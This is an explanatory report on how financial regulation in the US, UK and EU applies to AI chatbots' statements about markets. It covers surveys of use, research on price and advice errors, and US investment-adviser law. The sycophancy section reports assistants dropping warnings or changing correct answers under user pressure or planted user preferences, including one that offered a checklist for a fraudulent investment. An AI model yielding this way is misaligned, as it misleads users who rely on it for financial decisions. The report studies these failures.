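# How financial regulation applies to what AI chatbots say about markets and prices

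## What chatbots say about markets, and which rules each kind of statement meets

Financial regulation governs who may sell, advise on or promote investments, and what anyone may say in public about their price. Legislators wrote most of it with brokers, banks, newspapers and salespeople in mind. People now also ask about investments using general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are not sold as financial services. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), and some of them want to know what a share costs, where its price is heading and whether to buy it. Most providers, the companies that build and run these assistants, hold no financial licence.

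A chatbot's reply to a question about markets may be a fact, a prediction, advice or something close to an advertisement, and different rules apply to each. Several of these rules also depend on facts that aren't in the reply, such as who runs the service and whether someone paid for a product to be mentioned.

### Activities, not technologies

Financial regulation depends mostly on what a business does rather than the tools it uses. A business that advises people on their investments needs a licence whether it gives the advice in person, by post or through an app. Lawyers use the term "regulatory perimeter" for the boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. The main regulator for shares and other securities (tradable investments) is the Securities and Exchange Commission in the United States and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)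 in the United Kingdom. In the European Union, national authorities enforce shared rules, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates them.

The older tests still mostly determine which rules apply to a chatbot's remarks about markets. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, compared national approaches. UK regulators apply their existing frameworks to AI. US financial regulators generally do the same, alongside a fast-changing set of state AI laws. The EU's AI Act adds obligations across all sectors, but the high-risk financial uses that Mills gives as examples are credit scoring and certain kinds of insurance underwriting, which are very different from conversation about share prices.

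According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, general-purpose chatbots are unregulated, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. Euronews (2025) reported that investment advice is regulated in the EU under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) and that, according to ESMA, no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give it.

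These two positions differ, though they sound alike. ESMA says that nobody has permission to give advice through these chatbots, but leaves open whether a provider is in breach if its chatbot advises anyway. The FCA's statement sorts tools by purpose, which fits poorly with a system that regulates activities. A general-purpose assistant can produce, word for word, a recommendation that a human adviser would need authorisation to give. Mills saw the same difficulty, warned that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions "without clear oversight", and recommended that the FCA adapt the regulatory perimeter.

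### Four bodies of rules

Licensing rules control who may give investment advice as a business. The clearest case of advice is a personal recommendation, which is advice to buy, sell or hold a particular investment that the adviser presents as suitable for a particular person or bases on that person's circumstances. "Someone in your position should buy this company's shares" is a personal recommendation, while "This company's revenue rose last year" is information. Much ordinary talk about investing falls between the two, and the three jurisdictions differ on how much of it counts as advice. The US definition of an investment adviser, for example, extends to advice about what securities are worth, though it excludes publishers of genuine publications of general and regular circulation, such as newspapers. Advising without a required licence is a breach even if the advice turns out to be good.

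Conduct duties apply to firms inside the perimeter. A licensed adviser must disclose costs, deal with its own conflicts of interest, and learn enough about each customer to judge what suits them. The UK's general Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A robo-adviser, meaning a licensed firm that gives investment advice mainly through software, owes the same kind of duties as a firm with human advisers. So does a deploying firm, meaning a licensed bank or broker that builds a customer service on another company's AI model. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) notes that the FCA regards firms as responsible for the AI services that third parties supply to them. A provider outside the perimeter owes its users none of these duties.

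Bans on misleading statements reach much further, because they apply to anyone, licensed or not. They mainly target market manipulation, which is conduct, including spreading false information, that gives a false picture of an investment's price, supply or demand. They protect the market as a whole as well as the person who heard the falsehood. However, liability depends on the speaker's state of mind, which narrows their reach. US securities fraud usually requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness. EU and UK market abuse rules go further and can cover a person who spread false information and ought to have known it was false. Both standards assume that the speaker has a state of mind, which makes them awkward to apply to statements generated by a language model.

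Promotion rules cover attempts to persuade people to invest. The UK has the most general rule. It defines a financial promotion as an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. An unauthorised business may not issue one unless an authorised firm has approved it or an exemption applies. The United States has no single equivalent, but its securities law requires people to disclose any payment they take from an issuer (the company or organisation that created the investment) to publicise a security. EU rules require firms' marketing to be fair, clear and recognisable as marketing.

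### Five sample answers

The differences are easiest to see in a single example. The user, investments and replies are all invented. A person with £8,000 in savings asks a general-purpose assistant about shares in a company called Norvale, which last traded at 310p (£3.10), and about a crypto token called ZED. A crypto token is a digital unit that people hold and trade on a blockchain, which is a shared electronic ledger.

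| Answer | The reply in substance | Rules it chiefly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norvale is trading at 420p. | Misleading market statements |
| 2 | Norvale will reach 500p by spring. | The outer edge of licensing; misleading market statements |
| 3 | You have £8,000, so put £4,000 of it into Norvale. | Licensing of advice; conduct duties, if a licensed firm runs the service |
| 4 | ZED is about to soar. Buy now. | Limits on promotion; misleading market statements |
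| 5 | The same words as answer 4, after ZED's issuer has paid for the placement. | Limits on paid promotion |

Answer 1 is a false statement of fact. It overstates the price by 110p, or 35%, but recommends nothing, so licensing rules hardly apply. It can still do damage, because someone who already owns Norvale will overvalue the holding, and someone who then sees the true price of 310p on a trading app may think the shares are a bargain. Nobody at the provider chose the number or knew about it, so a rule that depends on intent fits badly.

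The forecast in answer 2 is 61% above the last price. Nobody can call it false before spring, but it may mislead by implying a basis that does not exist. It names no action, so it is not a personal recommendation. However, professional analysts are paid to estimate what a share will be worth, and the American definition of an adviser covers people who give opinions on value. Lawyers in different countries would probably disagree about this reply more than about the other four.

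Answer 3 has every visible feature of a personal recommendation: a named share, an instruction to buy, and an amount drawn from the user's own savings. A human adviser who gave it in the course of business would clearly need a licence. The chatbot's provider would have to base its defence on something other than the wording, for instance that it is not in the business of giving investment advice. The argument would be different if the same reply appeared in a licensed broker's app, because the broker would have had to find out about the user's debts, income and need for ready cash before suggesting that they put half their savings in one company.

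Answers 4 and 5 would be identical on the screen. Both urge a quick purchase without referring to the user's circumstances. In answer 4, the enthusiasm may be an accident of the text on which the provider trained the model, and it is hard to say whose inducement it is. In answer 5, a business with tokens to sell has paid for the enthusiasm. The conversation would not show this difference, so the evidence would have to come from contracts and payment records. Both answers also raise the question of whether financial law covers ZED at all, which does not arise with a share. The EU has a dedicated statute, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), while elsewhere coverage can depend on how the issuer designed and sold the token.

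### How many people ask, and what they believe

Requests like the one behind answer 3 are common. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports an online survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, with quotas to match the population of current or savings account holders, a group that includes nearly every adult. In the survey, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of those, 72% used it to summarise or explain, and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do based on information they had given it. Roughly one UK consumer in ten was therefore asking for something that resembles a personal recommendation, although the question covered budgeting and debt as well as investments.

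Figures from other countries are similar, though each survey counts something slightly different. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reported a Gallup study in which 18% of the US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so 13% or 14% of all adults had used AI for it. Gallup polled 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). YouGov's *DIY investors are Americans using AI tools to make investment decisions* covers a narrower group, 854 US investors without a current financial adviser. Among them, 14% used AI tools to learn about investments (25% in Generation Z), and one in ten gave the availability of AI as a reason for not having an adviser. In the Netherlands,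 one consumer in seven had asked a generative AI assistant financial questions within a year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's report on a paper that the Dutch markets regulator published in November 2026.

The French markets regulator, the AMF, found a lower overall figure in a survey of 2,120 adults in September and October 2025, with 11% using AI as a source of information before investing. The share was 33% among people who held crypto-assets and 19% among stock market investors. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the people most likely to consult an assistant also trade where the law's coverage is least certain, as with ZED.

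Trust varies far more than use does, and much of the variation comes from whom the pollsters asked. Only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, Kemp reported, and no more than three in ten had even some. In the UK survey of April, 26% of consumers considered tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who already used AI for their finances. When the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026, a similar share, 56%, trusted AI tools. All the respondents owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. In this group, 47% trusted television and radio, 46% the press and 29% social media influencers. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, but that figure describes keen young beginners and would badly overstate use in the wider population.

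Most of the July respondents knew that AI can give wrong information (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%), though 38% thought it fine to invest on its output alone. Many were mistaken about the law. The FCA found that 44% believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, either from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of failed authorised firms, or through the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Neither body covers a tip from a general-purpose chatbot.

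The question in the April survey was more precise. Respondents had to imagine that they had used "a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini" for advice about investment options and something had gone wrong, then pick the remedies open to them. The correct answer was that none of the listed remedies applied. The FCA reported that 40% chose this answer, 39% did not know, and 21% picked a right to a fair hearing of their complaint, a route to the Ombudsman, or both.

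Among people who used AI for personal finance, almost the same share, 39%, answered correctly. But only 20% said they did not know, and 41% chose a remedy that does not exist. Users were more confident but no better informed. It is unclear from a single survey whether using AI leads people to the false belief or the false belief makes them more willing to use AI.

Most users' own habits give them some protection. Across six kinds of financial product, 62% to 80% of the people who had used AI while shopping compared its advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% followed its suggestion. The FCA would like providers to do more to correct the misunderstanding. In a speech on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked them for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers, EconoTimes reported. The FCA set no deadline.

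## How chatbots get prices and recommendations wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text. When a user asks what Norvale shares cost, the model generates the price in the same way unless the software around it fetches a real one. An assistant can take a price from its training data, from web pages found through a search, or from a live feed supplied by an exchange or data company. The false price of 420p in answer 1 could have come from any of these sources, and the user would see the same sentence in each case.

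### Prices from memory

Training stops at a cut-off date, usually months before the provider releases the model, so every price a model learned in training is old. Many of these prices are accurate for their date, but the model makes an error when it gives one as today's price. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested language models with 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The average score on price questions was 85%, with a full point for an answer within 1% of the true figure and half a point for one within 3%.

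Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the current share prices of ten large companies without giving it any data. None of its answers came within 5% of the live price. Six of the ten were:

| Company | Live price | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $217.95 | $163.00 | 25% |
| AMD | $559.31 | $103.00 | 82% |
| Apple | $346.96 | $134.70 | 61% |
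| Tesla | $407.43 | $1.00 | 100% |
| Alphabet | $322.88 | $1,630.00 | 405% |
| Amazon | $254.21 | $3,400.00 | 1,237% |

Share splits explain the two largest errors. In 2022 Amazon and Alphabet each turned every existing share into 20, which cut the price of a single share to about a twentieth. Adjusted for the split, the $3,400 answer for Amazon becomes $170, about a third below the live price, which would be a typical error for an outdated price. Without the adjustment, it is more than 13 times the live price. These two companies account for most of the average error of 210%, and the other eight answers were off by about 57% on average. The $1 answer for Tesla has no obvious explanation and looks invented.

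A model can decline to give a price instead of giving a wrong one. *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (2023) found that two small Llama 2 models gave share prices with average errors above $6,000, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 declined every price question when they had no outside tools.

A chatbot can also fetch a correct price for the wrong company if it relies on memory for the ticker, the short code (such as AMZN) that price services use to identify a share. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 got 90.4% of tickers right. *FinAI Data Assistant* (2025) found OpenAI's models almost perfect on the members of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, and slightly weaker on the latest members of the broader S&P 500. The remaining risk is probably greatest for small or newly listed companies, which appear less often in training text.

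### Prices from a web search

An assistant with a search tool may not use it. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked OpenAI models for investment advice and varied the instructions about searching. When search was merely available, the model used it for none of the client profiles. Encouraging the model to search raised the figure to 0.7%, and explicitly requiring it to search raised the figure to 99.9%. Consumer apps have their own instructions about when to search, so their rates will differ.

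When a chatbot gives an outdated figure, it can be hard to tell whether it skipped the search or found an old page. In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin asked the free version of ChatGPT on 10 March 2026 for the best UK savings rates and compared its replies with market data. ChatGPT put the top instant-access rate at 4% to 4.5%, when savers could get 5%. It also gave the deposit protection limit as £85,000, more than three months after the limit had risen to £120,000, and repeated the old figure when Jenkin asked again. It gave the right figure only when Jenkin asked for its source. Jenkin blamed out-of-date websites, while OpenAI pointed to the model's training cut-off and recommended turning on the search tool.

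Chatbots still get market data wrong when they can search the web. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose correct answers update daily from a professional data service. The questions are in Chinese and cover shares, funds, indices and interest rates in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States. Six recent models took the test with ordinary web search but no access to the professional data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest at 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 (76.2%), GPT-6 Astra and Step 5 Preview (both 74.5%), GLM-5.3 (73.3%) and Kimi K3 (70.9%). The test is deliberately hard, with many obscure securities and none of the question types that every model got right in a trial, so the error rate on Apple's share price would probably be much lower.

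The models usually searched several times and compared two or three pages. Their mistakes came mostly from mismatches between what a page showed and what the question meant:

- Data companies restate old prices after splits and dividends, and they use different methods. Two websites can therefore give different figures for the same share on the same day without either being careless.
- Some Hong Kong shares go days without a trade. The latest price is then the one from the last day on which somebody traded, but models reported a later day with no trades.
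- For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some models copied 1.247% from another website when the official figure was 1.2439%. A professional might care about that gap, but few savers would.

Correct answers go out of date quickly. Over three days in September 2026, the correct answer changed in 76 of 109 cases, and repeating the previous day's answer would have failed more than 60% of the time. Chatbots' results on individual questions were also unstable. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 of 85 questions right on Monday 14 September and the same number right on Wednesday 16 September, but 11 of its correct answers had become wrong and 11 wrong ones had become right. A user who checks an assistant once and finds it accurate therefore can't assume it will answer the same question correctly later.

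Web pages can also lead a model to confuse companies or dates. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, describes an assistant that was asked about Amadeus IT Group but looked up the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Another reply combined a 2024 share price with 2025 earnings, and a third used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data.

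### Prices from a live feed

When given live quotes, the same Mistral model that had valued Tesla at $1 reproduced all ten prices exactly. Rajpurohit and colleagues concluded that missing data had caused the errors and that a data connection, rather than a larger model, would fix them. Ten well-known shares are a small sample, but copying a number is easy enough that the result should hold for other shares.

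A chatbot with a price feed can still get prices wrong. Many free price services run about 15 minutes behind the exchange, because real-time data costs more, and an assistant that omits the time stamp will present a delayed quote as the current one. When prices are moving fast, the delay can matter more than a small error in the quote. The chatbot may also fail to use the feed. When Mistral-7B was asked to sort questions by the tool they needed, it assigned "What is AMD's stock price right now?" to the tool for company accounts, with 97% confidence.

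Assistants often add a calculation to a price, such as the change since last year. Of 100 financial calculations, Mistral-7B got 29 right and the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72. In one case, Mistral-7B reported a fall of 9.44% as a rise of 6.83%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 got 49 out of 50. Arithmetic errors are therefore now mainly a problem with small models, though ordinary software gets these calculations right every time.

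A chatbot can attribute real numbers to the wrong company. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their prototype about Nvidia's revenue, it presented sample figures for AMD as Nvidia's. An automatic check approved the reply because each number matched the system's notes, but it did not test whether the notes were about Nvidia.

Asking the same question several times isn't a reliable safeguard either. In another experiment, the same researchers altered one figure in a source passage by between 18% and 27%, then had Mistral-7B answer each question five times. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but the five answers agreed about as often as before. If the 420p figure for Norvale came from a bad web page, the assistant may well repeat it when asked again.

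### Savings limits and tax rates

Chatbots' information about tax and savings rules goes out of date, as their price information does, and users also make mistakes in their questions. In September 2025, the consumer group Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), which shelter savings and investments from UK tax. The question deliberately overstated the allowance, which was £20,000. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to exceed the limit.

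That was one of 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights. Experts marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. A single trap question can show that a failure happens but not how often, and the models behind these tools have since changed.

In a later test in 2026, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on had given different results, and mentioned a newer model, GPT-5.5. These are fair objections,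 though people who use the free version with its default settings may get replies similar to those Which? got.

### Forecasts

Answer 2 predicts that Norvale will reach 500p by spring. Researchers cannot reliably test a model's ability to make such forecasts by asking it to forecast past prices, because its training data may include them. The models in *Profit Mirage* scored 90% on questions about past price trends.

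Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk avoided this problem by collecting forecasts in real time. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index by how likely they were to beat the market that month. They simulated a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest, and compared its return with the index's.

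The researchers asked the assistant in three ways. A simple request, meant to resemble a casual investor's, let the assistant choose its own method. A structured request specified 12 financial measures and how to weight them. A supervised request was also structured, but a person reviewed the answers and had the assistant correct its mistakes.

| Type of request | Average monthly return above the index | Shares correctly classed as beating or trailing the index |
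|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured and supervised | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from simple requests was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and ChatGPT's was negative. The other results look impressive but cover only ten months, as the paper acknowledges. The best one also came from an assistant working with a financially trained supervisor, whom the user in the sample conversation does not have. That user also asked about a single share, for which even the best method was right only slightly more often than a coin toss.

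Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that the assistants made errors less often as providers updated them, but that in January 2026 they still made mistakes in retrieval, calculation and interpretation. They gave examples of these mistakes but no error rates. The assistants' fluent explanations made the mistakes harder to spot.

### Advice that depends on one answer

Answer 3 tells the user to put half of their savings into one company, and the only personal fact it uses is the amount saved. A human adviser would have to consider much more. Ross and Lo tested whether models consider more when they have a client's full profile. They created 1,000 imaginary clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, attitude to risk and other characteristics. They then asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money among 20 products.

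No client had a single correct portfolio, so Ross and Lo measured which client characteristics the advice depended on. They fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from those characteristics, then calculated how much each one contributed to the prediction. For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the total contribution. They then squared each characteristic's fraction of the total and added the squares to get a score, which is 1 if a single characteristic decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, of which risk tolerance contributed 0.77 (0.88 squared).

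The full version of GPT-5.4 gave risk tolerance 55% of the weight, which suggests that newer models use more of the client's profile. Requiring a web search lowered that share only to 51% and made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients. Ross and Lo argue that such advice reflects how much risk clients are willing to take and neglects how much they can afford. Other researchers they cite consider a strong response to stated risk tolerance broadly appropriate. The disagreement matters most for clients who are willing to take risks but will need the money next year.

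*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined the same habit in seven newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7, and Mistral Large 4. The study used 800 real US households from a survey that had asked the same person about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Across the whole survey, 41% of respondents gave a different answer the second time. The study changed only that answer and kept every other fact at its 2007 value.

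Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by no more than about 4 points on average. Some people's attitudes really had changed, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But advice swung by similar amounts for a separate group questioned six months apart, with no crisis in between. When the answer was 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth.

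Warning the models that the answer might be unreliable had the side effect of raising the recommended stock holding for clients who wanted no risk from 4% to 22%. A clarifying question worked better, reducing the swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 in a scripted test where the client then corrected the answer.

### Favourite companies and default attitudes to risk

Models also tend to recommend the same few stocks. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 567,000 responses from seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, and DeepSeek-V3. The requests varied in budget, time period, risk tolerance, market conditions and type of product. Microsoft was among every model's top three stocks by money allocated, and Apple was in the top two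 for six of the seven. Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its stock money into Apple.

Zhi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount and approaches 1 when a few receive almost everything. The average was 0.94, and instructions to be fair or to reason step by step lowered it by only 0.02 on average. However, a high Gini index does not by itself prove bias in investment recommendations, because a fund that tracks the whole market also puts far more into Microsoft than into a small manufacturer. Qwen-Plus's allocation to Apple is better evidence of bias, because Apple made up only about 7% of the S&P 500 at the time.

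The authors suggest that models favour companies that appear often in their training text. If so, an unprompted tip for Norvale would be unusual. An unprompted tip for ZED would also be unusual, because all seven models gave cryptocurrencies the smallest share when they divided money between types of investment. These models are now old, and the result needs repeating on current ones.

When a user gives little information, a model has to rely on a default attitude to risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) had three models answer a broker's risk questionnaire 100 times each, as if they were investors. GPT-4o scored an average of 24.68, against 20.00 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.68 for Llama 3.1 70B. On the broker's scale, this made GPT-4o a moderately aggressive investor and the other two moderate ones.

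The differences were small compared with the effect of telling the models what kind of person to answer as. They scored between 9 and 11 when told to answer as a risk-averse person, and between 34 and 39 as a risk-seeking person. All three models date from 2024, although the paper is more recent. The researchers did not test whether a model that gives risk-seeking answers to a questionnaire also gives riskier advice, so that remains uncertain.

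### Pressure from a keen investor

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy or good judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The assistant raises a concern, the user insists they have done their research, and the assistant then drops the concern and suggests where to find a cheap loan.

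Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, measured how often this happens in financial analysis. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions with known answers about company reports. Accuracy usually fell only modestly when the user openly disagreed. GPT-5.2 scored 87% on one set of questions both before and after the user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, however, fell from 62% to 36% on a harder set.

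Background information about the user did more harm. When the researchers added invented beliefs and preferences that pointed to a wrong answer, GPT-5.2 fell from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro from 83% to 24%. Most models' answers seldom mentioned the influence of this information. An assistant that remembers a user's enthusiasm for ZED from earlier conversations could be vulnerable in the same way.

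*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports a very different result for fraud. The study ran 3,360 conversations with seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. In each conversation, the user asked about one of 12 investments, ranging from ordinary index funds to outright frauds. Half of the conversations opened with a neutral question and half with a user who was already keen to invest. In both cases, the user then pushed back against warnings. For comparison, 1,201 people played the adviser's role.

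None of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, while 13% to 14% of the people did. Users' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings about frauds, which averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for keen ones on a scale from 0 to 5. After further pressure, 16% to 26% of people withdrew their warnings, while the models withdrew theirs in at most 8% of conversations.

GPT-4o mini was an exception, as its warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points under pressure, and in one conversation it dropped the warning completely and offered a checklist for going ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash was another, as it warned too weakly about medium-risk products such as peer-to-peer lending. The models were also less likely than people to endorse good investments (44% against 78% for the low-risk funds), so part of their advantage may be general caution.

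The human advisers were members of the public, not licensed professionals, though most were financially literate. The frauds also had recognisable signs, such as impossible returns. A wrong price for Norvale or a confident forecast has no such signs, so resistance to scams offers little protection against either.

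## When US law treats a chatbot's provider as an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates investment advisers, which it defines as persons who advise others about securities or issue analysis of them, do so as a business, and receive compensation for it. A chatbot is not a person in law, but the company that runs it is. A provider that meets all three elements of the definition can still fall outside the Act if the publisher exclusion covers it.

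A company that meets the definition normally has to register with the SEC or state regulators. The Act's ban on defrauding clients applies even if the company never registers. In the sample answers, the person asking about Norvale is assumed to be in the United States.

### Advice about securities

Answer 3, which tells the user to put £4,000 into Norvale, is plainly advice about securities. Answer 2 recommends no action, but the definition also covers opinions on value, and a forecast that a 310p share will reach 500p implies that the share is worth more than its price. If the assistant explains its forecast, the answer is probably covered even if the provider objects that predicting a price is different from valuing a company, because the definition includes analyses and reports concerning securities.

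Much of what people ask chatbots about money doesn't involve securities. The Act doesn't cover help with a household budget, credit card debt or the choice of a savings account, however personal that help is. General advice about investing can meet this element even if it names no company, because the SEC's staff has long treated advice to choose securities over other kinds of investment as advice about securities.

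### The business of advising

Providers have a better argument on the second element, which is whether they are in the business of advising. They sell general-purpose software, and the model that discusses Norvale also writes poems and fixes spreadsheets, so it is uncertain whether they meet this element. Caspi, Felber and Gillis go further in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, arguing that no clearly identifiable person or company can be held liable for such a tool's financial advice. That goes too far, because the company that runs ChatGPT is easy to identify.

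Under a 1987 SEC staff release written mainly for financial planners, a person is "in the business" of giving investment advice if they claim to be an adviser or to provide investment advice, receive a clearly definable charge for advice, or give specific investment advice on more than rare and isolated occasions. Most chatbot providers avoid the first two, but the third is harder to avoid at their scale. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money each month. Many want help with budgeting, but if only 1% received a recommendation about a particular share or fund, that would be two million people a month.

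A provider gains little from arguing that advice is a small part of what its assistant does. The Act makes an exception for advice that is "solely incidental" to other work, but only for certain groups, such as lawyers, accountants, engineers, teachers and, on stricter terms, brokers. Software companies are not on the list. However, the staff's release does not bind a court, and a judge might decide that a company is in the business of advising only if it sets out to sell advice.

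### Subscriptions, advertising and free users

The Act does not define compensation either. Under the 1987 release, any economic benefit counts, even if a firm sells several services together and does not charge separately for the advice. On that reading, a monthly subscription to a chatbot is compensation, although most subscribers pay mainly for other things.

Free users are a harder case. The provider may earn money from showing them advertisements, and The Next Web has pointed out that ChatGPT now hosts advertising in the same product as users' financial data. The definition does not require the money to come from the person who receives the advice, so advertising revenue could qualify as compensation. But a court might want a closer connection between the payment and the advice, because an advertiser pays for attention and may not care what the conversation is about. Such a connection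 would exist if a broker paid the provider a fee for each customer who opened an account on the assistant's suggestion.

The SEC has also argued that a firm that is an adviser to one client is an adviser to all its clients, including those who do not pay. On that view, if a provider's paying subscribers make it an adviser, its free users would be advisory clients too.

In early 2026, a federal appeals court declined to accept that argument on the SEC's authority. The case concerned Evarist Amah, who raised about $698,000 from fellow members of his religion, according to the SEC's *Evarist C. Amah* (2026). The Second Circuit's *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Amah* (2026) describes how he misled them, including in a report that valued their investments at $439,751 two months after the account holding the money had fallen to about $10,000. The trial judge found that Amah had committed securities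 fraud and broken the Advisers Act.

The Advisers Act finding was difficult because the SEC had not established that these investors paid Amah, or that he expected them to. The trial judge reasoned that Amah expected fees from other clients, that an expectation of payment was enough, and that someone who qualified as an adviser to one client was an adviser to everyone he advised. This reasoning followed the SEC's own reading of the Act. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026) quotes the argument in the agency's appeal brief that "actual receipt of compensation is not required".

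On 24 February 2026 the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the fraud findings but set aside the finding under the Advisers Act. It relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that forbids judges to defer to an agency's interpretation simply because a statute is ambiguous. The SEC had cited its own interpretation as authority without defending it on the merits. The appeals court knew of no binding precedent on the question, called it "a novel and important issue of statutory construction", and sent it back to the trial judge.

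The trial judge never decided the question. The SEC dropped its Advisers Act claims, and in July 2026 the court entered a new judgment that cut Amah's penalty from $669,667 to $446,458. The appeals court's order has no precedential effect. Renshaw, Hacker and Keating (2026) stress in *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* that the appeals court did not say the SEC was wrong, and that another judge could independently reach the SEC's reading.

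The wording of the Act gives the SEC some basis for arguing that free users count. "For compensation" describes how a person carries on a business, and it is not obviously a condition that each client relationship has to meet. Unlike Amah, a provider has millions of paying customers, so the SEC would not need to argue that an expectation of payment is enough. It would still have to show that those customers pay for investment advice, and then persuade a judge that the free users count as well.

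### Lowe and the publisher exclusion

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration after he was convicted of several crimes, including misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters. The SEC sued to stop him, arguing that he was acting as an unregistered adviser, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

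Lowe's newsletters mixed market commentary with specific recommendations to buy, sell or hold. Readers could also call a hotline for current information. The Supreme Court had taken the case to consider a First Amendment question, but decided it on the wording of the Act and held that the newsletters fell within the publisher exclusion (see the long account in *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc*, Judge Marrero, 2024). Lowe could therefore go on recommending shares to paying readers without registering.

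The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the three tests that lawyers usually draw from the decision. The publication must give only impersonal advice. It must be genuine, meaning its commentary is disinterested and does not promote anything the publisher has a stake in. And it must circulate generally and regularly, rather than appear occasionally in response to market events.

The Court applied the last test generously. Lowe had advertised one newsletter as appearing twice a month but had produced only eight issues in 15 months. The Court still considered it regular enough because nothing suggested that he had timed the issues to market events. It was more concerned with the relationship between adviser and client. It thought the dangers that led Congress to pass the Act arose in personal communications, not in publications sold on an open market. It also gave weight to the SEC's failure to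 show that Lowe controlled subscribers' money or dealt with them individually about their investments.

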